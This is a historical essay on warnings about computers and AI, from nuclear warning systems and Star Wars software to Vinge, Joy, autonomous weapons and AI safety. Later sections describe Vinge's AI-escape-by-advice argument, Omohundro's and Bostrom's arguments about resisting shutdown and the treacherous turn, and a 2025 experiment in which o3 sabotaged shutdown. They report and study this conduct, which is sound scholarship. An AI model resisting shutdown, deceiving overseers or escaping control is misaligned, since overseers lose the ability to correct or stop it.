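Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), the group that later gave Weizenbaum an award, began in 1981 as an e-mail discussion at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Its members argued that computer scientists should tell the public what computers could not be trusted to do, above all in nuclear weapons systems. Alan Borning, a CPSR member at the University of Washington, published the fullest version of this argument in 1987.

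Borning agreed that the United States had been nowhere near war in 1979 or 1980. People had enough time to notice the errors, and two independent kinds of sensor were unlikely to fail together. He worried that these conditions might not hold in a crisis. Officers who half expected an attack would be less likely to blame a warning on the computer. Each side also watched the other's forces, so a false alarm that sent American crews to their bombers might lead the Soviet Union to raise its own alert, which American sensors would then detect.

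Borning cited a night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, when four alarming reports made one another easier to believe. American commanders heard of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. The jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were an escort for the Syrian president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on an exercise.

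He also argued that designers cannot list in advance everything a warning system will encounter. In October 1960 the radar in Greenland detected the rising moon, and the system reported a massive attack with 99.9% certainty because nobody had considered the moon when specifying the system. Engineers usually find such omissions by testing a system under real conditions, but nobody could test the American and Soviet warning systems together at high alert. Carter (1985), writing in *Scientific American*, noted that some uncertainty about nuclear war would remain however good the equipment and training.

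Borning pointed out that if the United States adopted launch on warning, it would almost certainly activate the policy only in a crisis. It would then be admitting that the warning system was not wholly reliable, yet relying on it at the most dangerous moment. The American false alarms came in fairly calm periods, so they cannot show whether he was right about crises. Petrov's false alarm came in a tense period, and he still doubted the computer, but one officer's response on one night is weak evidence.

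### Johnson's lawsuits

In August 1985 Clifford Johnson, who worked with computers at Stanford, contributed an item titled "Can a Computer Declare War?" to the RISKS Forum (1985), an online digest about computer hazards. Around the same time, he sued the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, over that question. The American constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but Johnson argued that the government was operating a launch-on-warning capability. With so few minutes to respond, he said, the warning computers and the officers following their procedures would in effect make the decision.

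Federal courts dismissed Johnson's suits without a trial on whether the computers were reliable. Their main reason was that the control of nuclear forces is a political question, which American judges leave to Congress and the president because the law gives courts no standard for deciding it. A court would also have needed secret war plans to establish whether the capability worked as he said. The dismissals therefore left open whether he was right about the computers, but they show that someone who thinks a nuclear warning system leaves people too little control has to persuade politicians, because no judge will order a change.

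### Parnas and missile defence

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", was to detect Soviet missiles and shoot them down, largely from space, which meant telling warheads from decoys. The programme's office appointed a panel on the computing this would need. *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985) reported that the panel's nine members received $1,000 a day. One of them, David Parnas, resigned on 28 June 1985.

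Parnas was a leading authority on software engineering and had worked on software for military aircraft. Unlike Weizenbaum and most critics of SDI, he did not object to weapons research. His eight short essays, published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), were about whether anyone could trust SDI's software.

He began with the difference between software and most other engineering. A bridge that holds ten tonnes and twenty tonnes will hold fifteen, because small changes in the load cause small changes in the bridge. But a program can handle the inputs 10 and 20 correctly and fail completely at 15, and a large program can be in so many states that nobody can check them all. Computer chips also have many states, but they consist of small circuits repeated many times, so engineers can test one copy exhaustively. Programmers rarely have a reason to repeat the same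 code in this way.

Software becomes reliable because people use it, find the errors and correct them. Parnas noted that the Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and that the trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. SDI's software would have had no such period of use. Its designers would not know how Soviet warheads and decoys would behave until the day of the attack, and the attack might destroy an unpredictable part of the computer network. The battle might last about an hour, with almost no time for people to intervene and none to correct the program. Nobody could hold a realistic rehearsal, because that would take a full-scale nuclear attack. Parnas concluded that even if the programmers succeeded, "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence," that they had.

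He expected better methods to help only a little:

- Dividing a program into small modules makes each one easier to check, but many failures come from the way modules interact.
- Artificial intelligence programs of the time used rules of thumb taken from human experts. Such rules behave unpredictably outside familiar cases, and nobody had experience of fighting off a nuclear attack.
- "Automatic programming" lets people describe what they want in a more convenient language, but they can still describe the wrong thing.
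- A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification. It can't show that the specification is right about the enemy.

The last two points resemble Norbert Wiener's argument that people must be sure of the purpose they put into a machine they cannot stop. Parnas added a reason to think they could not be sure, because the enemy controlled most of what the program needed to assume about the battle.

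A much smaller system later showed what he meant by correction in use. In the Gulf War of 1991, American Patriot batteries measured time in tenths of a second, which the computer stored with a tiny rounding error. The designers had not expected a battery to run for long without a restart. One at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, had been running for about 100 hours, and the error had grown to a third of a second. The radar searched the wrong place for an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Programmers had already found the fault, and the corrected software arrived the next day.

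### The case for the software

The rest of the panel, known as the Eastport Study Group and chaired by the computer scientist Danny Cohen, reported in December 1985 that the software was feasible if the programme chose the right architecture. The group criticised the military's contractors for designing the sensors and weapons first and then fitting the software around them. It recommended many battle stations that coordinated only loosely. An error in one station would then be less likely to disable the others, and engineers could test a few stations and infer how the whole system would behave.

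Having the stations work independently is the best answer to Parnas, because it changes the system he said nobody could trust. He replied that the stations would still need to share information to tell warheads from decoys and to avoid all shooting at the same target. Stations running the same program would also all fail in the same way if its designers had misjudged the decoys. The performance of a few stations would predict that of the whole system only if their failures were independent, and nobody could establish that before an attack.

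Other defenders pointed to large programs that already worked. Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories compared the task with running the telephone network. Unlike a missile defence, the telephone network is in use every day, and its engineers can repair it when it fails. In January 1990 an error in a software update spread through AT&T's long-distance switches and blocked about half of all calls for nine hours. Callers tried again later, which would not be possible during a missile attack.

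John McCarthy, who had opposed Weizenbaum in 1976, objected that the critics claimed more than their science supported. In *Computing for SDI* (McCarthy, 1985), he wrote that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. In a letter that July, McCarthy (1985) accused the critics of speaking beyond their competence to help the campaign against SDI. He was right that no theorem ruled out the software, and some critics did talk as if one existed. But Parnas's argument does not depend on such a theorem, because he could accept that a correct program might exist and still ask how a president would know that he had it.

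The two sides also disagreed about how good the defence had to be. Reagan's stated goal was to free people from the threat of nuclear weapons altogether, but many supporters came to defend SDI as a way of making a Soviet attack less certain to succeed, which a system that stopped half the missiles might do. Parnas's argument is very strong against Reagan's goal and much weaker against the more modest one, although planners would still not know in advance whether the system would stop half the missiles or none.

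### What the argument changed

Parnas's resignation made the front pages, and in December 1985 he repeated to a congressional committee that the country could have no confidence in the software, as Gordon (1985) reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois had organised a pledge to refuse SDI money. More than 6,000 scientists and engineers signed it, including most of the faculty in many leading physics departments. Their reasons included cost, physics and the arms race, so the pledge is only partly evidence of Parnas's influence. The pledge did not leave the programme short of researchers, because companies and weapons laboratories did most of the work.

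Parnas had a documented influence on Congress's technical advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment. In 1988 the office discussed his argument at length and judged that such a defence had a significant probability of "catastrophic failure" the first time it was used in a real war. Congress still funded the programme, but gave it less than Reagan asked for. The programme's planners reduced their aims step by step, and the Clinton administration renamed it in 1993. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the American Physical Society had reported that the beam weapons needed at least another decade of research. Those two reasons would probably have been enough to scale back the programme even without the doubts about its software.

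Missile defences tested in war, such as Patriot, have since improved a great deal. Parnas would have predicted this, because the operators see real attacks, the attacks are small, and programmers can fix the software between them.

### Commitments on AI and nuclear weapons

In the 2020s governments began to promise that they would not hand nuclear decisions to AI. In 2021 a US commission on AI and national security recommended that the government publicly affirm that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. The Biden administration made its own commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or stop using nuclear weapons. It also said that the United States could still launch under attack but did not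 rely on doing so. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment that year.

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind. It is narrower than the American policy because it covers the decision but not the information on which leaders would base it. Neither country offered the other a way to check that it was keeping to the statement.

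Congress put a version of the principle into the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024. The provision declares it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the way weapons function, the checking of orders from commanders, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. A 2023 bill that Congress did not pass would have gone further by barring federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. A later administration can reinterpret a declaration of policy more easily than a ban on spending.

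In late 2026 these are still the main commitments, and none is a treaty. Russia has made no comparable public promise. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution in 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, without the support of Russia or the United States.

The 2021 recommendation is a documented source of the American position, while no comparable link to Borning, Parnas or Johnson is documented. The new commitments resemble CPSR's position, but military officers had their own reasons to want a person in charge. Brown praised "human safeguards" to Carter before CPSR existed.

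### When the person relies on the machine

The officers in 1980 could catch the error because their screens also showed direct readings from some of the sensors. These readings had not passed through the faulty computer, and they did not agree with NORAD's numbers. An officer who had only NORAD's numbers would still have been in the loop, but might well have believed them.

Borning thought this was threatened by "data fusion", the use of computers to merge reports from many sources into a single picture. A merged picture is quicker to read, but it hides the disagreements between sources that expose a fault. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, asks readers to imagine the officers looking at an assessment from a sophisticated AI program. They could have telephoned NORAD, but NORAD might not have known how the program reached its answer either. Automation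 bias would have made the officers even less likely to object.

Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, also found that direct readings were less of a safeguard than the senators suggested. Although NORAD had told the other posts several times that there was no attack, the Pentagon's duty officer escalated to a higher-level conference ten minutes after calling the first one. On 6 June, SAC sent its crews to their planes again, even though everyone knew the system was producing false messages. The officers were following checklists written on the assumption that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute. The checklists had no instructions for dealing with a system the officers did not trust.

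General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, argued in 2024 that AI could help by analysing data faster and leaving leaders more time, so long as people made the decisions. The extra minutes would be valuable if officers spent them checking the sensors, but planners could also use them up by waiting for more data before alerting anyone, or by shortening the procedure. In the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson says she would prohibit AI in nuclear command systems because engineers cannot be sure enough that it will work. She would also keep software of any kind to a minimum.

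The word "informing" in the American policy could cover this problem, since it extends the human role to the warning as well as the order. But a person can be present when a computer produces a warning and still be unable to check it. For the promise to have much effect, officers would need at least one source of evidence that the AI had not processed, enough time to consult it, and permission to report that they did not know. They would also have to remain willing to believe a true warning, which an officer trained to admire Petrov might ignore. Brown told Carter in 1980 that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a real one.

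## Vernor Vinge, Bill Joy and machines smarter than people

Parnas and Borning warned that computers might fail at a task people had given them, while Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, worried that computers would surpass people. In 1993 he named this event and predicted when it would happen. In 2000 Bill Joy, a leading software engineer, used similar fears to argue for giving up some research altogether. Neither explained very clearly why a capable machine would resist control, and other writers tried to explain this from 2008.

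### Vinge's forecast

Vinge presented *The coming technological singularity* in March 1993 at a symposium that a NASA research centre sponsored. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this a singularity, a point "where our models must be discarded", because people could not foresee what minds greater than theirs would do. He saw four ways to get there:

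- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

The first three depend largely on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge based his forecast on that trend. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge committed to a range, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

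Hardware forecasts were an unreliable way to date the singularity. Vinge wrote that most participants at a 1992 workshop expected computers to match the brain's processing power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the computers of 1992 might have been ten billion times less powerful than the brain. Vinge accepted that if this minority was right, the singularity might never happen. Even with adequate hardware, he expected many false starts in developing the software.

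Vinge took the idea of a runaway from I. J. Good but thought Good had avoided its most disturbing consequence. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be a human tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

### Confinement, rules and bans

The engineer Eric Drexler wrote *Engines of Creation* (1986), which popularised the idea of building things molecule by molecule. He thought people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them physically or building rules into them, then examining the results. Vinge rejected both safeguards.

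On confinement, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their own houses, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. An hour for the masters would be 114 years for the prisoner. Vinge argued that, given years to think, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. The masters would let him out themselves to benefit from the advice.

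The argument assumes that the prisoner wants to leave, and Vinge gave no reason why a machine would. It also assumes that the masters follow advice they cannot check. Masters who checked everything would be safer but would get less out of the machine, and Vinge's case against built-in rules starts from the same loss of usefulness. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition between people would favour the more dangerous models. He expected legal bans to fail for the same reason. Every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage, he wrote, that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

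Whether these claims about competitors are true depends on how much they give up for safety and whether they can see what their rivals are doing. Vinge treated the outcome as inevitable, but governments do sometimes hold back. Many prohibit human cloning, and nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person. Cloning is a weak precedent, though, because it offers far less money and military power than AI.

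Vinge had hoped that improving people with better tools and interfaces, which he called intelligence amplification, would be a safer route. After reviewing his own proposals, he was sure only that they might give people more options. One of his readers had observed that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that a creature built from scratch might be gentler than an enhanced human, who would still be shaped by millions of years of deadly rivalry.

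### How long a runaway would take

Whether Vinge's runaway happens in months or never depends on how much faster each generation of machines works compared with how much harder the next design is. For example, the first machine might need two years to design its successor, and every machine might work twice as fast as the one before.

| Difficulty of each new design | Years for the first three generations | Ten generations | Unlimited generations |
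|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 2, 1, 0.5 | 4.0 years | 4 years |
| 1.5 times the last | 2, 1.5, 1.125 | 7.5 years | 8 years |
| Twice the last | 2, 2, 2 | 20 years | No limit |
| Three times the last | 2, 3, 4.5 | 227 years | No limit |

If *r* is the growth in difficulty divided by the growth in speed, each generation takes *r* times as long as the previous one. When *r* is below 1, the total time never exceeds 2/(1 − *r*) years, however many generations follow, but when *r* is 1 or more, it grows without limit. Improvements can therefore become harder to find and still arrive at shorter and shorter intervals, as in the second row.

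No real process would produce unlimited generations, because factories need time to make chips and experiments need time to run. The first row is still troubling for anyone who hopes to supervise the process, since everything after the fourth generation happens within three months.

Past research has clearly grown more difficult. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists calculated that keeping chip density doubling at its usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But those researchers did not think any faster than their predecessors, so the chip industry's history cannot show which row of the table would describe machines that do.

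### Joy's case for giving up some research

Joy had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and co-founded Sun Microsystems, where he was chief scientist. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired*, Joy (2000) wrote that his unease began with a 1998 conversation in a hotel bar with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with robots.

The passage that troubled Joy most in Kurzweil's forthcoming book was a quotation from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning here. The passage argued that people could lose control without deciding to hand power to machines and without machines seizing it. People would let machines make more decisions because the results were better, until the decisions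 that kept society running were too complex for people to make. Turning the machines off would then "amount to suicide". Control could be lost this way even if the machines had no wishes of their own. Weizenbaum had described something similar inside a single organisation that could no longer do without a program nobody understood.

Joy's own argument covered three fields: genetic engineering, robotics, and nanotechnology, which works with matter at the scale of molecules. He thought they differed from earlier dangerous technologies in two respects. First, their products might copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. A device that copied itself every hour, with nothing to stop it, would have nearly 17 million descendants after a day. Second, Joy expected that knowledge alone would be enough to use them, without rare materials or large plants, whereas building an atomic bomb had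 required both scarce materials and closely guarded information. An individual or a small group could then do what only states had been able to do.

Joy's most vivid example came from Drexler, who had warned that tiny artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and reduce the living world to dust in days. Nanotechnologists called this the gray goo problem. Joy had stopped worrying about it in the early 1990s because physicists told him nanotechnology might not work. He changed his mind in 1999, when a colleague told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. He now thought the breakthrough to *assemblers*, machines that build products molecule by molecule, was quite likely within twenty years. He also expected computers to be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030.

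Joy rejected defensive shields. Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, but Joy replied that it might attack the biosphere itself. He saw one realistic alternative, which he called *relinquishment*: limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons unconditionally and the international treaties against biological and chemical weapons that followed.

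### Replies to Joy

John Seely Brown, Xerox's chief scientist, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, answered Joy that April in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They accused him of tunnel vision for looking at technology and leaving out the society around it. In the 1950s futurists had predicted a small nuclear plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties had slowed nuclear development to a crawl. Genetically modified food had looked unstoppable a year earlier, but now consumers were boycotting it and Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds.

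Brown and Duguid also complained that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial. They argued that going from a computer simulation of a molecular device to runaway nanotechnology was an enormous step, and that nobody had described a route in any detail. In a longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they agreed that self-replication deserved attention but thought that without context people overestimate the threats and underestimate the solutions.

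They were right about nanotechnology but less accurate about computers. They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the learning ability, common sense or linguistic competence of a five-year-old, and language models have since refuted at least the part about language. Their nuclear example also partly supports Joy's argument. Much of the public pressure they described followed the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and it did not prevent a nuclear arms race. Learning from accidents protects a society well only if it survives the first one and can still correct the cause. Joy had made this point in his essay, warning that people who do the right thing only as a last resort may lose the chance to do it at all.

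A more practical objection is that nobody could enforce relinquishment. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply on a website for enthusiasts of radical technology, dismissed it as unrealistic. Joy recognised much of the difficulty. Other countries can measure the radioactivity from nuclear tests, and governments could separate military from civilian nuclear work fairly well. But in the new fields, companies would do research for commercial reasons in thousands of laboratories. Inspectors would need access to trade secrets, and the harder it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, the more they would need to see. Joy proposed new protection for intellectual property, an oath for scientists, and whistleblowing.

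Joy's favourite precedent, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, shows how serious the objection is, because it does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Russia acknowledged in 1992. Negotiators spent years drafting a protocol for checking compliance, but the United States rejected it in 2001. The treaty was still worth having, because most countries that signed have apparently kept to it. But Joy feared what a single group could do, and a ban that most people obey gives little protection against that.

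### What Congress asked for

In April 2003 a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives held a hearing on the social effects of nanotechnology. Its briefing paper summarised Joy's essay and noted that many experts considered his predictions better suited to science fiction, but credited him with having "energize[d] a debate". Kurzweil was among the witnesses.

That December, the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) became law. Congress told the national programme to consider ethical and social concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". It also ordered a one-time study of responsible development, covering self-replicating machines, their release into nature, defensive technologies and AI. A workshop paper in the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical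 Issues in Engineering* (2004) observes that Drexler's admirers often linked nanotechnology with AI, and Joy had done the same.

The hearing paper documents Joy's influence on what Congress asked about, but Congress restricted no research. The act authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for five agencies and made American leadership in nanotechnology one of the programme's aims, which is nearly the opposite of the relinquishment Joy proposed.

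Congress assigned the work to the National Research Council, which advises the government on science. Congress also asked whether *molecular self-assembly*, in which molecules join into structures without anyone placing them, was a feasible way to manufacture things. The council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) found that self-assembly was feasible for materials and simple devices, and that industry already used it.

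Complex products are much harder to make because simple self-assembly has no way of correcting errors. If each part joins correctly 999 times in 1,000, an object with 1,000 parts comes out perfect about 37% of the time, and one with 10,000 parts only about once in 22,000 attempts. The committee went beyond its instructions and considered Drexler's more ambitious factories, which would position molecules mechanically. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems might become, because many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated in experiments. It recommended funding researchers who could provide such demonstrations.

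In its discussion of responsible development, *A Matter of Size* gave much attention to a more immediate danger, the toxicity of particles that companies were already making. Studies had found unusual damage in the lungs of mice and rats exposed to carbon nanotubes, but there were few data on people. The committee, prompted in part by a warning about self-replicating machines, called for more research on the particles' risks, with workers' safety as an early priority.

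### The sceptics at Asilomar

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, appointed about two dozen researchers to consider the long-term effects of their field. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, which Horvitz chose because biologists had agreed there in 1975 on precautions for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms.

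In its interim report that August, the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. Members suggested telling the public why radical outcomes were unlikely. They took other problems more seriously, such as criminals using AI, machines that imitate people, and legal responsibility for what autonomous systems do. They also wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes.

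The panel's doubts were good evidence of what well-informed researchers believed in 2009. They were weaker evidence of what would happen, because the short published report did not argue for them in detail, and few AI researchers then foresaw how quickly neural networks would improve after 2012. Horvitz cited the panel as the inspiration for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which he and his wife endowed at Stanford in 2014 to report regularly on the field.

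### An argument about goals

Vinge's prisoner wanted to escape, but Vinge never explained why a machine would. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown, try to copy itself and acquire resources, unless its designers took special care. It would do these things because they help it win at chess, even if nobody had given it a survival instinct.

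The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, gave it its shortest form: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." It needs four premises:

1. The machine has a goal and chooses whatever action it expects to achieve the goal best.
2. It understands that people can switch it off, and that it would then achieve less of its goal.
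3. It has some means of preventing this, at an acceptable cost to the goal.
4. Nothing in the goal gives enough weight to letting people switch it off.

A machine that meets all four has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, whether its goal is to fetch coffee or to cure cancer. For similar reasons, it would resist anyone who tried to change its goal. Norbert Wiener had warned that people might give a machine the wrong purpose, and Russell often quotes him. In the newer argument, a machine with the wrong purpose also has a reason to stop people from correcting it.

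Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so nobody should expect a machine to become kind as it becomes more intelligent. He also described a *treacherous turn*, in which a machine with bad goals behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise shut it down, and stops behaving well once they can't. If he was right, good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of good behaviour later, which undermines Lederberg's 1976 advice to trust a complex program only after experience had validated it.

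### Objections and a proposed remedy

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that the wish to dominate comes from evolution, and that machines have no such history. This is a good answer to stories about resentful robots, but not to Omohundro's argument, in which a chess-playing machine resists shutdown only because it would win fewer games if switched off. LeCun gave a stronger reply in a public exchange with Russell that year, when he denied the fourth premise by arguing that engineers would build in safeguards and correct them as problems appeared.

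The shutdown safeguard is harder to specify than it looks. Suppose the robot gets 10 points for fetching the coffee. If it gets nothing for being shut down, it has a reason to prevent shutdown. If it gets 20, it has a reason to provoke people into pressing the switch. If it gets 10, it has no reason to resist, but also no reason to keep the switch working. Nate Soares and three colleagues studied such problems in *Corrigibility* (2015) and found no fully satisfactory solution.

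Drexler, whose book had alarmed Joy, disputed the first premise. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that very capable AI could consist of many services that each complete a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a part, with no single system pursuing a long-term goal. A program that has to answer within a second gains almost nothing by surviving for another year. This is a strong objection to the phrase "almost any goal". It is less reassuring about agents built to work for days on open-ended tasks, which companies have commercial reasons to build.

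There is some experimental evidence. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, had language models solve a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow it. Two researchers at Google DeepMind then found that o3 complied every time if the instructions stated plainly that the shutdown took priority over the problems. The model had apparently been trying to finish its assignment, as Omohundro would have predicted. These experiments did not test a machine capable of a treacherous turn.

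Russell's remedy is to make the machine unsure of what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues analysed a robot that can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person always knows which case is true, letting the person decide is worth 6 on average (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0), because the person stops the plan whenever it would do harm. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch.

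The result weakens as people make more mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly 40% of the time, waiting is worth only 2, the same as acting, and if they make mistakes more often than that, the robot does better to ignore them. This matters given what experiments show about people who supervise automation. The robot must also be uncertain about the right things. Ryan Carey, then at Oxford, showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a robot with a mistaken model of human preferences may become confident in a wrong answer and stop deferring. Nobody has yet shown how to give a large language model the kind of uncertainty Russell's proposal requires.

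### Were the earlier alarms false?

Sceptics often reply to such warnings that people have raised similar alarms before and nothing happened. The dates Good predicted had passed by 2000. Vinge predicted in his abstract that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, but by 2023 nobody had a machine that surpassed people in general intelligence. His more careful range runs until 2030, so as of 2026 it could still prove correct.

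Vinge also said that a levelling off of hardware performance early in the 2000s would be evidence against his prediction. Processor clock speeds did stop rising rapidly around 2005, but manufacturers kept increasing total computing power by running more processors side by side, and modern AI depends on such chips. Vinge took seriously the possibility that he was wrong, and his list of his own writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, includes a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

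Joy did worse on nanotechnology. Twenty years later nobody had built a general-purpose assembler, and nobody has since. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, pointed out that gray goo would have to combine five abilities in one tiny package, including the ability to move around. Drexler himself wrote in 2004 that molecular factories would not need free-living replicators. The machines were not built because nobody knew how to build them, so Joy's warning was not one of what Brown and Duguid called "self-unfulfilling prophecies", which prevent harm because society acts on them. Joy's fear about knowledge has held up better in genetics. In 2002 scientists in New York State announced that they had made infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence and DNA ordered by mail.

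The largest relevant collection of cases concerns health and the environment. In a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms. They found only four in which a government had acted against a risk that turned out not to exist or to be far smaller than feared. These were the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976, saccharin, irradiated food, and the maize disease Southern corn leaf blight. In many of the others, the risk was real or scientists had not yet settled the question, and in some, no government had acted on the alarm.

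The review is good evidence that people are often too quick to call an alarm false. It does not show that only one alarm in 22 is mistaken, because it started from disputed cases and counted a mistaken alarm as false only where regulation followed. Neither Vinge nor Joy could have raised a false alarm by that definition, however wrong they were. Most of the 88 risks also resembled earlier ones, so scientists could test a chemical on animals or compare exposed workers with others, but nobody can run that kind of test on the first machine to surpass its makers.

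The record justifies distrust of anyone who predicts a date. The harm from a mistaken warning depends on how people respond to it. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and some of them developed a paralysing illness. The study that Congress ordered in 2003 cost little and was useful even though nobody had built an assembler. Joy's relinquishment would have done far more harm if he was wrong, because the genetic research he feared has also produced vaccines and treatments.

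## Autonomous weapons

An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Such weapons already existed when Vinge and Joy wrote about machines that nobody had built. One was the Harpy, a drone that Israel had made since the early 1990s. It circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into the radar. Campaigners have sought a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2012. In November 2026 governments agreed to write an international instrument about them, but did not agree on whether it would be legally binding.

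### Sharkey and the campaign

In August 2007 Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, warned in the *Guardian* that armies meant to let robots decide whom to kill. The US Army had just sent three armed robots to Iraq. Soldiers drove them by remote control, but military planners wanted machines that needed less supervision. An American naval engineer had suggested that machines should target only other machines and leave the targeting of people to humans. Sharkey replied that a robot could not aim at a rifle without aiming at the person holding it. He added that it could hardly tell a rifle from anything else, and imagined one shooting a little girl who held out her ice cream to share.

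Two years later Sharkey founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. The small group wanted governments to negotiate limits on armed robots. The idea reached a much larger audience in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which recommended banning fully autonomous weapons before any army deployed them. It described a mother running after two children playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier would understand her fear, but a machine might detect only two armed individuals and a third person running towards it. That year Human Rights Watch also co-founded Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that now has more than 300 member organisations.

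These warnings influenced the UN. Christof Heyns, its special rapporteur on unlawful killings, cited both Sharkey and *Losing Humanity* in a 2013 report that asked governments to suspend work on such weapons. That November, governments agreed to hold talks about them.

### Four arguments against the weapons

The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters, to avoid attacks that would harm civilians excessively compared with the military advantage, and to take feasible precautions. Sharkey argued that no machine could do this. A farmer guarding his goats with a rifle may look just like a guerrilla. Whether blowing up an ammunition truck justifies killing two bystanders depends on what the ammunition is for, which can change within a day. Michael Schmitt, an American military lawyer, replied in 2013 that a weapon with these shortcomings could still be lawful in some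 places, because a commander could use it against tanks in an empty desert or warships far out at sea. Schmitt was right, so the argument from the laws of war supports limits on where armies use autonomous weapons better than it supports a total ban, and it will weaken if the machines improve.

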